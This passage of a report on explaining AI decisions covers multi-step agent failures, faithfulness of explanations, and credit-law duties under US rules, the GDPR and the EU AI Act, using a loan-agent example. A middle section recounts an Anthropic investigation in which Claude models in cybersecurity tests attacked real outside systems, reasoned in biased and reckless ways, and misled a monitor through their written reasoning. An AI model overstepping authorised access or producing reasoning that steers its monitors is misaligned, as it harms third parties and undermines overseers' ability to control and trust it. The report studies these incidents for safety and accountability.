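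An explanation is "faithful" here if it matches the log. It can report every action and observation correctly without describing the computation by which the model chose its actions. The method also can't recover anything the software didn't log, and the researchers have so far tested it only on question answering.

### Failures between the parts

Each part of the loan agent worked correctly. The payroll system returned the correct monthly income, the calculator divided correctly, and the policy search found the current limit. The model was right to refuse given a figure of 528%. The error arose because one part supplied a monthly figure and another needed an annual one.

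Zhu and colleagues argue that explanations of separate components can't reveal failures that develop over several steps. In their example, an agent misperceives something at step $t$. The error limits its reasoning at $t+2$, affects its choice of tool at $t+4$ and causes a visible failure at $t+7$. A component explanation can account for the choice of tool, but not for the failure of the whole sequence. Systems with several agents can also fail because agents misunderstand messages, wait for each other forever or pass errors from one to the next. If a system handles many users at once, a failure may leave thousands of component explanations, and someone first has to work out which ones belong to the failed request.

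The argument is persuasive about explanations that stay within one component, but it doesn't show that studying components is useless. Someone who compared the payroll system's output with the calculator's input, and knew what each was supposed to mean, could find the error. They would need a record of what passed between the parts and what each part assumed. Zhu and colleagues present no experiment, but they suggest building test systems with planted failures to find out which methods can trace them.

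They also want to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, instead of by how accurately it represents a model's internals. This standard suits a lender that wants to repair its agent, but it shouldn't replace tests of faithfulness, because an explanation can improve people's decisions while misrepresenting the system, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed.

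Explaining the whole system also helps to assign responsibility for errors. The payroll company, the model provider and the lender could each show that their part worked as intended, and the blame might then fall on the loan officer who was supposed to supervise the agent. Zhu and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for the system's errors.

### Why the model chose the action

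Even a complete log does not establish why the agent used 4,333 as the annual income. The agent may have overlooked the letter, or it may have detected the conflict and given the payroll system more weight. The log may include the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the choice.

An agent's reason for acting matters most when the action is harmful. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove that a model has harmful aims, because it may have acted for benign reasons. Past investigations of worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

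Anthropic's investigation of three cybersecurity incidents shows how much an explanation can change when researchers test the model as well as read the log. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had often written that the systems they found were part of a simulation.

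By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its explanation. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the configuration error and two problems in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

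The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding log. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so much less often in the context of the task.

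The researchers then returned to particular points in the log, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from each point several times. This applies the idea of replacing one part of a system to the middle of a trajectory. At one point just before a harmful decision, they strengthened the signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the log included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model gave up its original plan in every run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

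Reminding the model which systems the task covered also helped, but the effect faded within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns had followed. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it was already following that course of action.

The other models behaved differently under the same kind of configuration error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most replays, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

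An explanation of the incidents has to cover both the test environment and the models' behaviour. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. If the explanation stopped there, the company would fix the connection and leave the models' behaviour unchanged. But explaining only the models' behaviour would not show how a test had reached real systems.

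The evidence about the models has limits. The replays began from logs in which the model had often already misbehaved, and another model simulated some tool results. Language models did much of the grading, and the researchers couldn't check every judgment. Tools for reading the model's activations gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

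The incident also exposed a weakness in using language models to read execution traces. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, the reasoning helped, because the monitor detected the harm only when the model mentioned it. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would therefore not solve the problem.

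Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in its models' training, but it did find one decision that probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score for biased reasoning of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. That decision is part of the explanation for the biased reasoning, but it isn't recorded in any of the execution traces.

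## What the law asks to have explained

A lender that has traced a refusal to an outdated policy or a misread payroll figure still has to decide how much to tell the applicant. The legal minimum depends on where the applicant lives. US credit law requires the lender to give the main reasons for the refusal. EU data protection law gives people a right to know how an automated decision works, and the EU's AI Act adds a right to know what part an AI system played in a decision. Bank supervisors mostly want to know whether a model works well across all applicants.

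### Reasons for a refusal in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons to anyone they refuse. Lenders can use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a blank space for others. *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, considered ticking a box enough only if the reason was specific and was one of the principal reasons for the decision.

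This duty suits a classifier with named features. A lender can rank the features by how much each one lowered the applicant's score and report the top few. But "lowered" implies a comparison with someone else. Suppose a simple scorecard adds up points for three features, where more points are better, and the lender approves anyone with at least 130:

| Feature | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who only just passed |
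|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 58 | 45 | 70 |
| Card debts | 32 | 40 | 36 |
| Years in job | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 132 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant falls short only on card debts, by 8 points, so the notice would list debts as the reason. Compared with applicants who only just passed, the same applicant is 12 points short on income and 4 on debts, so the notice would list income first. Both notices would be specific and based on correct arithmetic. Shapley values and counterfactuals can similarly give different reasons for the same refusal.

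The main reason can also change from one almost equivalent model to another, as it did in Caraker and colleagues' simulation. A notice can still be accurate, because it only has to describe the model the lender used.

The first step of this procedure is hard to apply to free text, because a letter has no list of features to rank. The lender could score sentences instead, but "your sentence about the divorce" isn't a reason until someone works out what in the sentence mattered. It may have been the debts it mentioned, the divorce itself or the phrase "got out of control". Suppose the lender rewrites the letter in neutral language without changing any facts, and refusals fall from 9 in 10 runs to 3 in 10. Then the wording was a main cause of the refusal. A notice that mentioned only the card debts would be specific and refer to real debts, but it would leave out a principal reason.

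The law requires the stated reason to be both specific and accurate. The easiest solution is to copy the reason the model wrote in its reply, which would usually be specific but may not be accurate, because models often don't mention what influenced their answers. The applicant's divorce raises a further problem, because US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. If the model counted the divorce against the applicant and a filter deleted the sentence mentioning it, the notice would look lawful but be incomplete. Restoring the sentence would make the notice accurate, but the refusal would still be unlawful.

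A lender could avoid much of this by using the language model only to fill in the loan form from the letter and leaving the decision to an ordinary scoring model. The reasons would then refer to named features, and the applicant could check the completed form for mistakes. But the lender would lose any information the form has no field for, such as the brother who could help with payments, and that information may be why it wanted to read letters.

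### US guidance in 2026

In May 2022, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders still owe specific reasons even when complex algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that lenders therefore could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the CFPB would not accept a general statement that the applicant had failed to meet the lender's own standards.

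The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued a new circular, 2026-03, on 5 May 2026, which again holds lenders that use complex algorithms responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. The number and content are so close to those of the 2022 circular that the article may describe the earlier one by mistake. Even without a circular, a lender that owes accurate reasons and can't find them seems bound to break the law whenever it refuses someone.

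The CFPB also changed Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the main changes concern discrimination, not notices of reasons. One removed all references to disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects on a group, even if the lender didn't intend to treat the group differently. The firm adds that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

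If courts agree, explanations of individual decisions will probably matter more in discrimination cases. Under the old rule, an applicant could rely on figures showing that a model refused one ethnic group more often, if the lender had no good business reason for the difference. Without that rule, the applicant would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity. For a language model, the case could depend on whether the model inferred ethnicity from a name and used the inference. Swapping the names in otherwise identical letters would give good evidence, but only the lender can easily run that test.

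### The logic of an automated decision in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, rather than a list of principal reasons.

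The leading case on this right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court ruled that the agency had infringed the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved.

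The customer still had to get the ruling enforced. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes how the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data but gave only limited explanations. The dispute reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

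Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the result as a duty to explain the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm. A formula alone rarely helps anyone to understand or challenge a decision. Most people could follow the scorecard with three features, but not a forest of 1,000 decision trees or a language model, which are also formulas. Some lenders use open models, so the algorithm is already public, but an applicant who downloaded its billions of parameters would still not know why the lender had refused the loan.

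A formula also leaves out much of what determined the outcome. In the loan assistant example, the decisive principle was the outdated 40% limit on card debts, which was in the prompt, not in the model's parameters. An explanation of the procedure and principles applied to this applicant would have to include the limit, and probably also that the assistant took the debts from a credit record, but it might not have to cover neurons or attention.

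The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A lender that described its current policy, with a limit of 50%, would give a clear and plausible account of a rule the assistant had not followed. Outsiders have difficulty checking such accounts, and the headnote of the judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the subjects of the case.

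Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub, the solution in such cases is to hold closed proceedings. If a lender rents a language model, the dispute would probably be about the lender's hidden instructions and policy documents. The model's parameters are more secret, but they are of little use to the loan applicant.

It can be unclear whether a decision is "solely" automated. In the example, a loan officer signs the refusal, so the lender might argue that a person made the decision. The Court took a broad view of a similar question in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to accept or reject a customer. By the same reasoning, an officer who signs whatever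 the assistant writes probably doesn't take the case outside Article 22, but one who reads the file and often overrules the assistant might.

### The role of the AI system: Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system as well as fully automated ones. As the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page shows, the right has several conditions:

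- The decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Systems under point 2 of the annex, which concerns critical infrastructure, are excluded.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The lender must provide them because it is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

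The loan assistant shows how the three duties differ. If it refused an applicant whose card debts were 44% of income, accurate explanations might read as follows:

| Duty | What the lender has to explain | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The principal reasons | Your card debts are too high for your income. |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The logic of the automated decision | Our software compares the card debts in your credit record with your annual income and refuses above 40%. |
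| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A language model read your letter and credit record and drafted the refusal. A loan officer signed it without changes. Your debts were 44% of income and the limit was 40%. |

The US notice gives the specific reason the model acted on, but the applicant couldn't tell from it that the policy was out of date. Both EU explanations include the 40% limit, which an applicant could compare with the 50% the lender now uses. Only the last explanation reveals that a person was supposed to check the result. None of the rules behind these explanations requires the lender to say how the model computed its answer from the text.

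A piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The overlap is large for fully automated refusals. Article 86 could add more when an employee really makes the final decision but relies on a system's assessment, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply then.

It is uncertain whether applicants can use the right yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and most duties that go with them, will not apply to the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the omnibus is officially known, attributes the postponement to late technical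 standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The omnibus left Article 86 unchanged, and the article is not in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a credit system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit system falls under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists such systems and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

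Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A lender that introduced its assistant in November 2027 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 until it redesigned it. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change, though replacing a policy document hardly would.

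Under the omnibus, a company that provides a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This could help a lender that builds its own assistant on a rented model and doesn't have the information it needs. The provision applies from December 2027.

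### What bank supervisors accept instead

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model's errors could cause the bank to lose money or break the law, and explaining each decision is only one way to find out. In April 2026 the three main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing these risks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the change and withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

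The new guidance treats a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, even though a language model that reads a letter and writes "probability of repayment: 0.8" would seem to fit its description of a model. Banks therefore have detailed guidance for scoring applicants with decision trees, but not for doing so with a language model.

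Such a bank is still supervised. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative and agentic systems fall under the general expectations for managing risk. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) notes that supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. Inaccurate notices to refused applicants would be one such violation.

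The software company Domino's *SR 26-2* describes three kinds of validation for ordinary models. Banks review a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. Recognised tools for the design review include analysing how the model reaches its results and comparing it with alternative models. A bank that couldn't attribute a score to individual features could still offer other evidence, such as how many approved borrowers repaid.

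Banks often buy models whose workings the seller keeps secret. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that banks should understand these models "to the extent possible" and monitor their performance. The same approach could work for a rented language model, although its provider may update it at any time and past results may then be a poor guide.

More specific rules may follow. The regulators said in April that they would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* explains that such a request helps agencies decide whether to act but doesn't impose rules. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman has also called for an assessment of whether its guidance on AI is "fit for the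 future".

### Whether testing can replace a reason

Good testing arguably serves the purposes of a notice of reasons better than the notice does. One purpose is to expose discrimination. A lender can check for it by swapping the names in 1,000 letters and seeing whether the decisions change, while an applicant who sees only one refusal can't tell whether a different name would have led to an approval. Another purpose is to discourage arbitrary decisions, and comparing a model's predictions with actual repayments tests directly whether its decisions are arbitrary. If no method can reliably find the principal reason for a refusal, a notice that names one anyway may mislead the applicant more than a statement that the lender doesn't know.

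The opposing argument is that tests on many applicants can't protect someone whose own case went wrong. Suppose an agent mistakes monthly pay for annual pay in one application out of 500. Its records would show that it read the income correctly 99.8% of the time, which might satisfy a supervisor but wouldn't help the applicant it refused. If the lender had written that card debts were 528% of income, the applicant would have seen at once that something was wrong, and might have been the only person able to notice. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses from the Austrian social affairs ministry, says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

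Human review doesn't guarantee that the payroll mistake will be found either. A loan officer who sees only the refusal is no more likely to find it than the applicant is. An officer who can see the execution trace might find it in a minute, but the applicant would still depend on the officer to look.

The argument for testing is strong when a supervisor wants to know whether a bank should use a model at all. It is a much weaker reason to tell an applicant nothing, because a lender can also test altered copies of the applicant's letter and report which change turned the refusal into an approval. This gives the applicant something to check or dispute. If several changes would each have been enough, the lender still has to choose which to call the principal reason.
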